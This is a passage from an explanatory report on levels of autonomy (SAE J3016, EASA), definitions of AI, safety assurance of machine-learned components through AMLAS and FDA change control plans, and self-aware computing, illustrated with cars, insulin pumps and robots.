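|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice the lorry? | The driver | The system | The system |
| Who must act? | The driver, even if the system usually brakes | The system, until the user takes over at its request | The system |
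| Who must bring the car to a safe stop if the trip cannot continue? | The driver | The user | The system |

At Level 2, the system may well detect a lorry and brake, but the driver must still watch for it because the system can recognise only some objects and events. If the car does not slow down, the driver must brake or steer at once, without waiting for a warning. A driver who is reading a message still has this role but is neglecting it.

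At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road. The system has to detect a lorry and respond to it, since SAE International counts urgent responses to objects as part of normal operation. A system that noticed the lorry late and handed over control a second before impact would not meet the definition, because a Level 3 system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after asking a person to intervene.

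The user may still have to act once the immediate danger has passed. If the feature can stop behind the lorry but cannot find a way round it, the system asks the user to take over, and the user either drives round or parks somewhere safer. The user must also respond to obvious faults without being asked. If debris from the lorry bursts a tyre, the user is supposed to notice the pull on the car and respond without any other warning.

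Some Level 3 systems can reach a safe stop on their own when there is a clear hard shoulder, but they are still Level 3 if they depend on the user in other cases. A user who has fallen asleep is still the designated fallback. The manufacturer may add a function that stops the car in its lane if nobody responds, but SAE International does not count that function towards the system's level.

At Level 4, the person is a passenger and can sleep through the event. The system has to avoid the lorry and, if it cannot continue, stop the car by itself. It may request a route past the obstruction from a remote assistant, as in SAE International's example of unexpected roadworks, but the system still does the driving. It may also prompt the passenger to drive, but it cannot depend on the passenger accepting.

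Braking behind the lorry is part of ordinary driving, whereas a fallback by the system ends in what SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car could park on the shoulder or stop in its lane, depending on the fault and the surroundings. Even a stop in a fast lane may satisfy the definition, so an assessor needs separate evidence that the stop is safe enough.

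### EASA's levels for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how it works with its human users. The version of this scale in EASA's 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization has four levels.

- Level 0: AI automates the gathering and analysis of information, with no direct interaction with the user and no link to decisions.
- Level 1: AI helps people to gather information, analyse it or make decisions.
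- Level 2: people and AI cooperate or collaborate, and the AI-based system makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3: the AI-based system may carry out operations with limited or no human intervention in real time.

If a maintenance van stalls on a runway, a system that points it out to the pilot of an approaching aircraft is at Level 1. A system that also aborts the landing while the pilot supervises is at Level 2, and one that does so without supervision is at Level 3. EASA also subdivides the levels. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes Level 1A as assistance to people and Level 1B as cognitive assistance with their decisions. This subdivision roughly matches Parasuraman and colleagues' distinction between handling information and selecting an action.

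EASA has made more regulatory progress on the lower levels. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the agency opened a three-month consultation in November 2025 on its first regulatory proposal for AI. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, as Unmanned Airspace reported. EASA addresses Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, a technical guidance document that it opened for comment for ten weeks. The draft covers operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

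### Objections to a single number

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the US Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. It objected that levels draw attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that a vehicle operates at one level throughout a mission, although the division of work may change between take-off, search and landing. The task force wanted designers to state which functions the person and the machine perform in each phase, and at each rank from operator to commander. Bradshaw and colleagues endorsed this criticism a year later, and included the belief that levels are scientifically useful among their seven myths.

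J3016 has a similar problem, which SAE International acknowledges. The division of roles is independent of the conditions in which a system works, but the taxonomy combines these two dimensions "for simplicity". One cruise control might work only at low speed and another at all speeds, yet both are Level 1. Stating the operational design domain along with the level solves much of the problem.

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing what a system can do, and where, separately from what the person must do. Its main evidence is a three-hour workshop with seven experts in Europe, supplemented by a small selection of media reports and owner's manuals. This evidence suggests plausible sources of confusion but cannot show how common they are.

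Kim and colleagues place lane keeping assistance at Level 1 and describe it as keeping the car in the centre of its lane. SAE International calls that Level 1 feature "lane centering" and uses "lane keeping assistance" for a system that intervenes only momentarily, which is Level 0. Specialists can evidently disagree about a feature's level because they mean different things by its name.

A feature's level also depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do, rather than on measured performance. SAE International says that no practical set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it from knowledge of the design. A Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 because it cannot handle one particular road. A prototype designed for Level 4 keeps that level during road tests, even if a test driver supervises it constantly and sometimes has to intervene.

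Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warns against treating a level as evidence of safety. In his *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021), he points out that a vehicle can conform to J3016 without being safe, and that J3016 does not require a Level 2 car to check whether its driver is paying attention. Because the design depends on the driver's attention, a safety case for such a car would need evidence about it, which the label "Level 2" does not provide.

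Numbering the levels can also lead people to rank the systems. SAE International says that the levels are names for categories, that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and that people should not use terms such as Level 2.5. Manufacturers have nevertheless promoted "L2+" systems, which often allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel. Kim and colleagues note that these are still Level 2 systems, although the plus sign makes them sound close to Level 3. A driver misled by the name may stop watching the road for hazards such as a stalled lorry.

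A higher level can be safer or more dangerous than a lower one. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 transfers the job of watching the road from a person to a machine. Whether this reduces risk depends on how well each does the job, and on how well the person takes over when asked.

### What levels are good for

SAE International defends its levels on the grounds that they allocate roles and were never meant to rate safety. A supposed Level 4 feature that sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback is really at Level 3, but SAE International says this does not show that the feature is unsafe or fails to comply with J3016, which imposes no requirements. The levels give engineers and legislators a quick way to say who is supposed to be driving, which regulators need to know to write rules for drivers.

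The taxonomy has also changed as the industry learned more. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how the taxonomy began as a common technical vocabulary and grew to cover human roles, and later fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

Critics have struggled to find a better alternative. The German Federal Highway Research Institute explains the technology to the public using three modes, "assisted", "automated" and "autonomous". These are easier to remember, but they bring back the disputed word "autonomous". An earlier study that Kim and colleagues discuss found no best names for Levels 2, 3 and 4, the levels people most need to tell apart. Kim and colleagues suggest a detailed scheme for experts and a few clearly distinct modes for everyone else, but they accept that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to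 devise.

The SAE levels are not safety ratings, so criticising them as bad ratings is a mistake. The criticism of their numbering is stronger, because SAE International chose numbers that rise with the machine's share of the work and then had to tell readers not to rank them. A level gives an assessor a useful starting point because it identifies the human duties on which the design depends. At Level 2 the assessor needs evidence that drivers keep watching the road, and at Level 3 that they can take over in time.

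### How the degree of automation affects people

The division of work also affects how well people do their share of it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments on this effect. They used the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues to rank automation by degree. The degree rises when a machine does more of one function, or moves from handling information to choosing and carrying out actions. They examined routine performance, performance when the automation failed, workload, and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening).

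More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload, but it tended to worsen situation awareness and performance after a failure. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. In the pump, this is roughly the difference between predicting low blood sugar and choosing the dose. A wearer who no longer chooses doses may manage better day to day but cope less well when the algorithm fails.

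Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged this conclusion in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They doubted that results from simpler experimental tasks would carry over to complex workplaces. They studied professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the predicted trade-offs. They concluded that designers of complex plants should not rely on the general relationship between degree of automation and human performance.

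Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study had used an unsuitable kind of automation, lacked a measure of routine performance, assessed situation awareness poorly and may have been too small to detect the effect. They also thought the operators' own ratings gave the lumberjack effect some support. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) later argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers had defined "failure" too narrowly to account for the problems people have with automation in real accidents.

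The simulator results are a good reason not to treat the lumberjack effect as a law, but they come from one demanding setting and do not show that the effect is absent elsewhere. Nuclear operators work in trained crews with written procedures, while a motorist using a Level 3 feature usually has neither and may be more like the laboratory volunteers in this respect. A manufacturer that relies on motorists to take over would therefore need to test them with its own system, including when that system fails.

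### Autonomy set by awareness and controllability

A system's ability to cope can change from one minute to the next, which a fixed level of autonomy cannot reflect. In *Governance & Autonomy*, Gharib, Lollini and colleagues (2020) propose setting the level for each activity according to two conditions. The first is awareness, which is whether the system can perceive its surroundings by itself or depends on another system for information. The second is controllability, which is whether it can detect and avoid, in time, any obstacle that might prevent it from performing the activity safely.

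| Source of awareness | Activity is controllable | Activity is not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself | Full autonomy | Limited autonomy |
| Another system | Partial autonomy | Limited autonomy |

Their worked example is overtaking on a two-lane road, and the "system" whose autonomy they adjust is the human driver. If the stalled lorry is on such a road, a driver has to use the oncoming lane to pass it. On a clear, straight stretch, the driver can see enough to pass safely and has full autonomy, while the car's assistance system has no authority over the manoeuvre.

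If a bend hides oncoming traffic, the driver may depend on a roadside unit that detects vehicles and transmits their positions. The manoeuvre is still controllable with this information, so the driver has partial autonomy, and the assistance system may monitor and warn. If an oncoming car is too close, the manoeuvre is uncontrollable whatever the driver knows, so the driver's autonomy becomes limited, and the assistance system may brake or prevent the lane change. Gharib and colleagues call the authority to monitor and warn "expert" power, and the authority to take control as well "legitimate" power.

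In the dangerous case, the assistance system checks the manoeuvre at four steps: when the driver judges the gap, pulls out, passes, and returns to the original lane. It can prevent the driver from starting. If it detects during the pass that the driver cannot finish safely, it halts the manoeuvre and returns the car to its place behind the slower vehicle.

The same rules could apply to an automated car. It might have full autonomy where its own sensors suffice, partial autonomy where it depends on a roadside unit, and limited autonomy where it cannot pass safely and another system or a person may overrule it. Unlike an SAE level, this grade would change from one stretch of road to the next and would record the car's dependence on outside information.

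The proposal depends heavily on judging correctly whether an activity is controllable. Gharib and colleagues assume that the assistance system judges gaps better than the driver, and they illustrate the model with a scenario instead of testing it. If the system wrongly decided midway through overtaking that the driver could not finish, it might brake the car in the oncoming lane and create the danger it was meant to prevent. Controllability also has only two values in the model, so the system may treat a slightly doubtful gap the same as a hopeless one. Gharib and colleagues plan to reconsider this and to extend their scheme to all six SAE levels.

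An assessor also has more to examine when autonomy is adjustable than when it is fixed, because the safety case has to cover each division of authority, the transitions between them, and the estimates of awareness and controllability that trigger those transitions.

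## Artificial intelligence and adaptiveness

A level of autonomy specifies how a person and a machine divide the work, but not how engineers produced the machine's software. They may have written its rules by hand or trained a model on data, and many people now use "AI" to mean the second approach. Gammelli and colleagues describe AI as a source of tools for making robots autonomous. These tools used to be mainly structured reasoning and search, but more recently have been machine learning. Some autonomous machines use no machine learning, and some machines that depend on it need a person's approval before they act.

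### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

Four familiar machines show that the two properties vary independently. "Supervises" here means watching the machine at work and correcting it, and is unrelated to "supervised learning", a way of training a model.

| | A driver supervises | No driver supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written software | Cruise control | Driverless metro |
| Learned software | Camera-based driver assistance | Robotaxi |

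Engineers can write down what cruise control software must do, such as hold the set speed and disengage when the driver brakes, and test it against those requirements. The rest of the safety case concerns the driver, who must notice when to override the system and be able to do so.

A driverless metro also runs on hand-written software, but has no driver to correct it. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives London's Docklands Light Railway as an example and says that such systems have good safety records. Barriers keep people off the tracks, and signals control the traffic. An assessor needs evidence that the barriers and signals keep the surroundings this simple, and that a train reaches a safe state by itself after a fault.

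Camera-based driver assistance has the reverse problem. The driver is still there, but a learned model recognises the lane markings and vehicles, and no written rule defines what counts as a vehicle. The manufacturer needs evidence that the training and test images represent the roads where people will use the system, and that drivers catch the model's mistakes. A better model can make it harder to show that drivers catch mistakes, because drivers who rarely see one may stop looking.

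A robotaxi needs the evidence about images and cannot rely on a driver. It also has to stay safe if it leaves its operational design domain, where McDermid and colleagues note that handing control to a person may be impracticable or unethical. However, they suspect that systems with shared control, around SAE Levels 2 and 3, may pose higher risks than those at Levels 4 and 5. The robotaxi is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous of the four systems, even though it needs the most evidence about the machine.

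Vehicles often combine conventional and learned software. McDermid and colleagues divide an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and allow either kind of component in understanding and deciding. A robotaxi might recognise pedestrians with a neural network and brake according to a hand-written rule, so an assessor has to ask how engineers produced each function.

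### Two definitions of AI

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system also infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each part of this definition.

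The autonomy requirement excludes very few systems. A system needs only "some degree of independence" from people, and a program meets the requirement even if a person types in all its data, provided that nobody specifies its exact output. Cruise control would probably qualify. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may", and the Commission treats it as a separate dimension from autonomy. Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends mainly on whether it performs inference. Inference includes machine learning and logical reasoning from knowledge that human experts have encoded, but not merely executing rules written entirely by people.

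Even the European Commission has trouble drawing that last boundary. Its guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but exclude a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules. They present early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The Commission accepts that no list can settle every case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The uncertainty often has little practical effect, because the vast majority of systems face no requirements under the Act even if they count as AI.

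ExamAI, a German project on auditing AI, uses a narrower definition. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) reserve "AI" for software that is "not explicitly programmed and hard to interpret". They chose this definition to name the software that existing safety standards do not handle.

Suppose diabetes specialists write several hundred dosing rules for an insulin pump, and a reasoning program combines them. One rule might reduce the dose if the wearer has just exercised and glucose is falling. This expert system is AI under the Commission's main account, though the Commission's remark about non-AI medical systems leaves some doubt. Adler and Klaes would not count it as AI if a reviewer could interpret it. The rules may still interact in ways nobody foresaw, but the reviewer can trace a bad dose to the rules that produced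 it.

If the pump's controller is a neural network that has learned to choose doses by trial and error on simulated patients, the pump contains AI under both definitions. The Commission gives the example of a robot arm that learns to grasp objects in a similar way.

The definitions disagree again about a network that only imitates an older method. For example, engineers might train a network to produce the same doses as a well-established optimisation method, but much faster. The Commission's guidelines exclude learned approximations of such methods from the definition of AI, whereas Adler and Klaes would include this network if nobody could interpret it. Their definition is more useful for safety assurance, because the network's doses may differ from the original method's on inputs for which nobody has compared the two.

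Under Adler and Klaes's definition, an autonomous system must also have software that is hard to interpret. This suits their subject, machines that combine autonomy with such software, but it excludes a driverless metro with hand-written software.

### What a learned component lacks

Conventional verification starts from a specification, and for some systems engineers can write an exact one. Veith, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow an example in which two railway tracks merge to cross a narrow bridge. The safety requirement is a single line of logic:

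NOT (train from the west on the bridge AND train from the east on the bridge)

An engineer can check a model of the signals against this formula, and a single counterexample shows that the design is unsafe. The formula doesn't require that any train ever crosses, so the engineer needs a separate requirement for that.

Nobody can write a formula that is true of all images containing a pedestrian and false of all others. Developers supply examples instead, and the training algorithm finds a pattern that fits them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements they can write for it. The gap is especially troublesome for rare events such as accidents, where the data contain few examples and developers most need a concrete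 requirement.

Test results for a learned component also depend on how well the data represent its use. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose reported accuracy was impressive, although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. A high overall score on similar data would be weak evidence that the model works well for women. Poorly chosen tests can also mislead developers of conventional software, but the behaviour of that software is not learned from a sample of data.

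Learned models are also harder to repair. When hand-written software fails a test, an engineer can usually find the faulty line and work out what else a correction would affect. If a learned model misses pedestrians in bright sunlight, there is no faulty line to correct. Its developers can add sunlit images to the training data and retrain it, but this may also change its behaviour at night, so they have to repeat the tests it has already passed.

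A detector can also cause an accident without malfunctioning. If it fails to detect a person in a dark coat, its hardware and code may still be working as built. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, explain that ISO 26262, the car industry's established safety standard, covers hazards from malfunctions, and that ISO 21448 complements it by covering hazards from functions that are not good enough for the conditions they operate in.

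Many older standards use safety integrity levels, which rise with the risk that a safety function has to control. Tables in standards such as IEC 61508 list development measures for each level. Adler and Klaes doubt that adding tables for machine learning would work, because the standards have no measure of how effective the existing software techniques are. This makes it hard to identify an equally effective set of techniques for learned software.

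At the highest integrity level, the target failure rate for a safety function is between one in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Learned models for common classification tasks generally misclassify between one case in 10 and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual precautions. The comparison is rough, because the targets formally apply to random hardware faults and a wrong classification does not always lead to an accident. Still, it suggests that designers should be reluctant to let a highly critical safety function depend on a single learned classifier.

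### A pedestrian detector in the AMLAS process

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a process for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages, and its developers illustrate many of them with a pedestrian detector for an automated car.

In the first stage, engineers set the scope by starting from the hazards of the whole car and deciding what the detector must do to help control them. In the guidance from Hawkins and colleagues, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement is stated without reference to neural networks, and it may be less demanding if a separate, conventional component also detects people.

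In the second stage, engineers translate this into requirements they can measure in a model's output. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Other example requirements are to place each person within 5 pixels of their true position and to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The detector must also work in all expected lighting conditions and for people in any pose.

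Such numbers need a justification, because a detector with 93% accuracy could make all its mistakes on children or wheelchair users. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30, though both errors lower an ordinary accuracy score by the same amount.

Data come next. The images must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, which for this detector means that:

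- the camera sits where it would on the real car, so aerial photographs are excluded;
- the images cover different times of day, weather and kinds of street lighting;
- people label pedestrians consistently, including those partly hidden behind something;
- the numbers of examples do not neglect important groups or conditions.

A complete data set soon becomes unmanageably large. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. For most practical systems no data set can cover everything, so developers must identify the gaps and argue that they are acceptable.

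In the fourth stage, model learning, developers train candidate models and choose among them using internal test data. If the candidates fail in bright sunlight, the developers may return to the previous stage and collect more sunlit images. They must log their decisions, because several models may meet the requirements while each performs best on a different type of object.

Verification, the fifth stage, uses data that the developers have never seen. If they knew which images the testers would use, they could train a model to handle those images without fixing the wider weakness. The testers look for realistic ways to break the detector, such as blurring parts of an image as dirt on the lens would. They may also use mathematical proof, but its results can be hard to interpret. For example, a proof that the detector's answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 0.06 reveals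 little about how it performs in rain.

In the final stage, deployment, engineers install the model in the car and test the whole system, first in simulation and then under controlled conditions. They also make the car check that important assumptions still hold during operation. For example, if they developed the detector only for daylight, the car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. A robotaxi may have no driver, so it would need another fallback.

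The rest of the car can compensate for some of the detector's errors. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, the car decides whether a pedestrian is present by taking the majority result from several consecutive images. If the detector is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority result from five images is right about 94% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a dark coat that hides someone in one image will probably hide them in the next.

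Borg and colleagues tested how practical AMLAS is by applying it to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. They believe theirs is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who did not develop it. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of documentation and evidence, and the resulting safety case was large even though they had deliberately kept the operational design domain minimal. They also learned that simulated images are particularly limited as negative examples, from which the model learns what is not a pedestrian, presumably because real streets contain many more things that look a little like people.

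Borg and colleagues argue that they have sufficient evidence for SMIRK's learned component, but that evidence applies to a simulated car. They published the software and the safety case so that others could examine them. Deciding how much evidence would be enough for a real road is harder. McDermid and colleagues, who include several of AMLAS's developers, acknowledge that their approach is not precise about this. AMLAS makes gaps in an argument easier to find, but an assessor still has to judge whether those gaps matter.

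### Frozen, updated and learning in use

Adaptiveness is a system's capacity to change its own behaviour after it has been put into use. An AI system does not necessarily have this capacity, because its developers may have fixed the learned model before release. For example, a robotaxi with a fixed model can be highly autonomous without being adaptive.

Adaptiveness doesn't require AI. An insulin pump might use a simple hand-written formula to estimate how strongly its wearer responds to insulin, and revise the estimate each week. The pump's response to the same glucose reading would then change over time, even though a reviewer could read every line of its program.

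Three arrangements are common enough to compare, and they need different evidence.

| | What changes after release | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing in the model | Tests of the released model, and checks that its conditions of use still match the data |
| Model updated by its maker | The maker replaces the model from time to time | Renewed tests of each version, including abilities the old version had |
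| Model that learns in use | The system changes its own model | Limits on what it can learn, and checks that work without the maker present |

A frozen model is the easiest to assess because the assessor examines the same model that people will use. Its performance can still get worse if the world changes. For example, a pedestrian detector might perform worse if electric scooters have become common since its developers collected their images.

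Updates can correct this, but each one needs new evidence. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and a retrained model would usually need to be verified again too. An average improvement is not enough, because a new detector might find more people overall but fewer who use wheelchairs.

AMLAS focuses mainly on models that finish learning before deployment. It relies on verification data that the developers have not seen, and on people who examine the results before release. Learning in use is much harder to reconcile with this kind of evidence. If ten thousand pumps each learn from their own wearers, they become ten thousand slightly different controllers, and nobody tests each one every night.

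One solution is to limit what can change. The manufacturer could let the pump adjust a single number within a range that trials have shown to be safe, while an independent limit on the dose stays fixed. The safety case then has to cover the whole range and the speed of adjustment instead of one setting. This works less well for a neural network with millions of adjustable values, because small changes to many of them can have effects that are hard to predict.

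### Changes approved in advance

Under US law, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new decision from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

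The FDA's guidance for devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second, a modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The third, an impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

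For example, the maker of an insulin pump might plan to retrain the model that predicts low glucose as more wearers provide data. The protocol could require new test data from both children and adults, and forbid a release if the new model misses more low readings than the old one in either group. The maker could release a retrained model under the plan only if it passed these tests. It could not use the plan to release a model for a new type of insulin unless the plan mentioned it.

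The approach suits changes that manufacturers can describe in advance, but much of the difficulty then lies in choosing the tests. The FDA approves the protocol without having seen the future model, so a new kind of failure can go undetected if the protocol does not test for it. A series of small updates may also leave the device very different from the version the FDA examined. The law addresses this problem in one respect by requiring another manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparison to compare its device with the version authorised before any changes under the plan.

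A plan can also cover automatic changes, including those that differ between patients or hospitals. The manufacturer would then have to equip the device or its support systems to test changes and reverse bad ones. That is reasonable when the change is to a single number with a known safe range, but if a model learns freely, nobody may be able to describe the possible changes well enough for the FDA to approve them.

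### Current standards and robots with a single learned model

Standards bodies have begun to fill the gaps, mostly by adding to existing safety standards. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization followed ISO 21448 with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles. In aviation, EASA's 2025 regulatory proposal goes only as far as the agency's Level 2, which excludes learned systems that fly an aircraft without supervision. European machinery law has lagged behind. Adler and Klaes found in 2022 that manufacturers could hardly show that a machine complied with the relevant safety standards if it used AI for a safety function.

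Robots that run on vision-language-action models are a difficult case for all these methods. These models combine inputs such as camera images and instructions in ordinary language to generate the robot's movements. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards such designs, in which one learned model replaces separate components for perception, planning and control. They add that the robot still has to perform those functions in some form.

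The loss of separate components matters because AMLAS sets requirements for a component's output. The rule about boxes around pedestrians cannot apply to a model that produces no boxes. The model's developers would instead have to write requirements for the robot's movements, such as a maximum speed near people, and test the complete robot.

Letting people make requests in their own words also multiplies the number of situations to test. Twenty objects, ten room layouts and seven kinds of lighting give 1,400 combinations. If people might phrase each request in 50 ways, there are 70,000, and the robot may respond differently to "pass me the knife" and "give me the knife". The robot's task completion rate does not show whether it is safe, because it can complete a task and injure someone while doing so.

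Designers can reduce their dependence on a learned model by placing conventional limits on the system it controls. Adler and Klaes give the example of a robot that works beside people and has a gripper with limited speed and force. An assessor can test those limits without understanding the model, but they make the robot less productive even when nobody is near. A robot that slows down only when a person approaches would be more productive, but it would need a reliable way to detect people, which may itself depend on machine learning. Neither arrangement would prevent harm that doesn't depend on speed or force, such as the robot pouring bleach into a drinking glass.

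## Self-awareness

A robot that slows down when people approach is safe only while its brakes and sensors work. Engineers call a system self-aware if it can gain knowledge about itself during operation, such as whether these parts work, and use that knowledge. "Knowledge" here means information that a system holds and can act on, and doesn't imply conscious experience. The main definitions agree on this but differ on how much knowledge a system has to gain and what it has to do with it.

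### From autonomic to self-aware computing

The term owes much to efforts to manage large computer installations. In 2001, IBM warned that software was becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. It proposed "autonomic computing", in which computers manage themselves according to objectives that administrators set. Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. Horn said that an autonomic system "needs to know itself", as Lewis recounts in *Self-aware Computing Systems*.

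*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes a design in which an "autonomic manager" controls an ordinary component, such as a database or a printer. The manager works in a loop that engineers call MAPE-K, for "monitor, analyse, plan, execute" and the knowledge the four steps share. In an insulin pump with a blocked tube, the loop might run as follows.

1. Monitor: the pump records its glucose readings and the doses it has ordered.
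2. Analyse: glucose has stayed high after three doses, which suggests that the insulin is not arriving.
3. Plan: the pump chooses to ask for a new tube instead of ordering a fourth dose.
4. Execute: it suspends delivery and sounds an alarm.

The shared knowledge includes how quickly the wearer's glucose normally falls after a dose. The pump needs this information to infer a possible fault in the tube.

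Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs five new software modules. Tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system immediately goes back to the old version. It then uses log files and its record of module dependencies to infer which of the three caused the problem. Reaching a safe state before looking for the cause is sensible for physical systems too, but a car with a worn brake cannot do so by going back to an earlier version.

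By 2015, researchers had written at least 8,000 papers on autonomic computing. They had concentrated on systems that optimise themselves and paid much less attention to systems that repair or protect themselves, which matter more for safety. That January, Samuel Kounev, Jeffrey Kephart and two colleagues held a seminar on "self-aware computing", which they regarded as a subclass of autonomic computing. Dagstuhl's *Model-driven Algorithms and Architectures for Self-Aware Computing Systems* (2015), the record of the seminar, contains two definitions. The organisers started with three properties, all of them necessary: a system must be aware of its own software, hardware and goals, predict the effects of changes, and adapt so that it keeps meeting its goals. A working group then wrote a broader definition, under which self-aware computing systems

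- learn models of themselves and their environment on an ongoing basis, and
- reason with those models, for example to predict or plan, so that they can act on the results,

in accordance with higher-level goals, which may themselves change.

Under the broader definition, a system can act by explaining, reporting or suggesting, so it can be self-aware without adapting. For example, a pump might learn how its battery ages, predict that the battery will fail overnight, and only warn the wearer. This pump would not meet the organisers' definition, but it could meet the working group's. It is also easier to assess, because the warning does not change the dosing algorithm that the assessor examined.

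### Knowledge that the system can update

Lewis, Chandra and colleagues (2015), in *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems*, define computational self-awareness as one or more processes by which a system obtains and updates knowledge about itself and its experiences. They call behaviour based on this knowledge "self-expression". A system that has knowledge but cannot update or add to it is not self-aware in their sense, and they regard it as merely the product of an expert's programming.

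A car's mass shows why updating matters. Suppose the software contains the figure 1,800 kilograms, and the car sets its braking force from that figure. To slow down at 5 metres per second squared, it applies 1,800 × 5 = 9,000 newtons. With passengers and luggage, the car really has a mass of 2,250 kilograms, so the same force slows it at only 4 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

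distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 20 metres per second, the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of the predicted 40. The stored figure describes the car and was correct when an engineer entered it, but storing it does not make the car self-aware. A car that estimates its mass from its acceleration under a known force could correct the error before it next brakes.

A system can update this kind of knowledge without retraining its software. For example, a robotaxi can revise its estimate of its own mass on every trip without changing its pedestrian detector. The working group's definition may be stricter than Lewis's here, because it requires a system to learn models, and it is debatable whether revising one number in a fixed formula counts as learning a model.

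Lewis and colleagues also borrow psychology's distinction between private and public self-awareness. Private self-awareness is the ability to obtain knowledge from internal phenomena, such as battery charge or motor temperature, and needs internal sensors. Public self-awareness is the ability to obtain knowledge from external phenomena, including the system's situation, its effect on its surroundings and its role among other systems. A delivery robot uses private self-awareness when it detects that its battery is weak, and public self-awareness when it detects that pedestrians have to step off the pavement to get round it.

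### Five levels in one vehicle

Lewis and colleagues divide self-awareness into five levels, which they adapted from five kinds of human self-knowledge described by the psychologist Ulric Neisser.

| Level | What the system can obtain knowledge of | Neisser's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus awareness | What is acting on it now | Ecological self: I am the person in this place, doing this |
| Interaction awareness | How its actions and those of others affect each other | Interpersonal self: I am the person in this exchange |
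| Time awareness | The past and the likely future | Extended self: I am the person with these memories and routines |
| Goal awareness | Its current goals, preferences and constraints | Private self: only I can feel this pain |
| Meta-self-awareness | Its own awareness and how it uses it | Conceptual self: my ideas about what I am, such as a parent |

A robotaxi starting down a long mountain road illustrates the levels. With stimulus awareness alone, it detects that its brakes are hot and slows down. It keeps no record of earlier temperatures, so it cannot determine whether the brakes are heating up or cooling.

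Interaction awareness lets the robotaxi learn the effects of its actions. It learns that braking heats the brakes, which is private self-awareness because the cause and effect are both inside the car. It may also learn that drivers behind it follow more closely when it slows gradually, which is public self-awareness.

With time awareness, the robotaxi can compare this descent with earlier ones. If the brakes nearly overheated last week with one passenger, it can predict that they will overheat today with four.

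A goal-aware robotaxi must explicitly represent its goals, such as arriving by six, giving a smooth ride and keeping the brakes below a certain temperature. When it predicts that it cannot achieve them all, it can give up arriving by six. If engineers simply fixed a low speed for steep roads, the car would protect its brakes but would not be goal-aware, because the goal would exist only in the engineers' minds.

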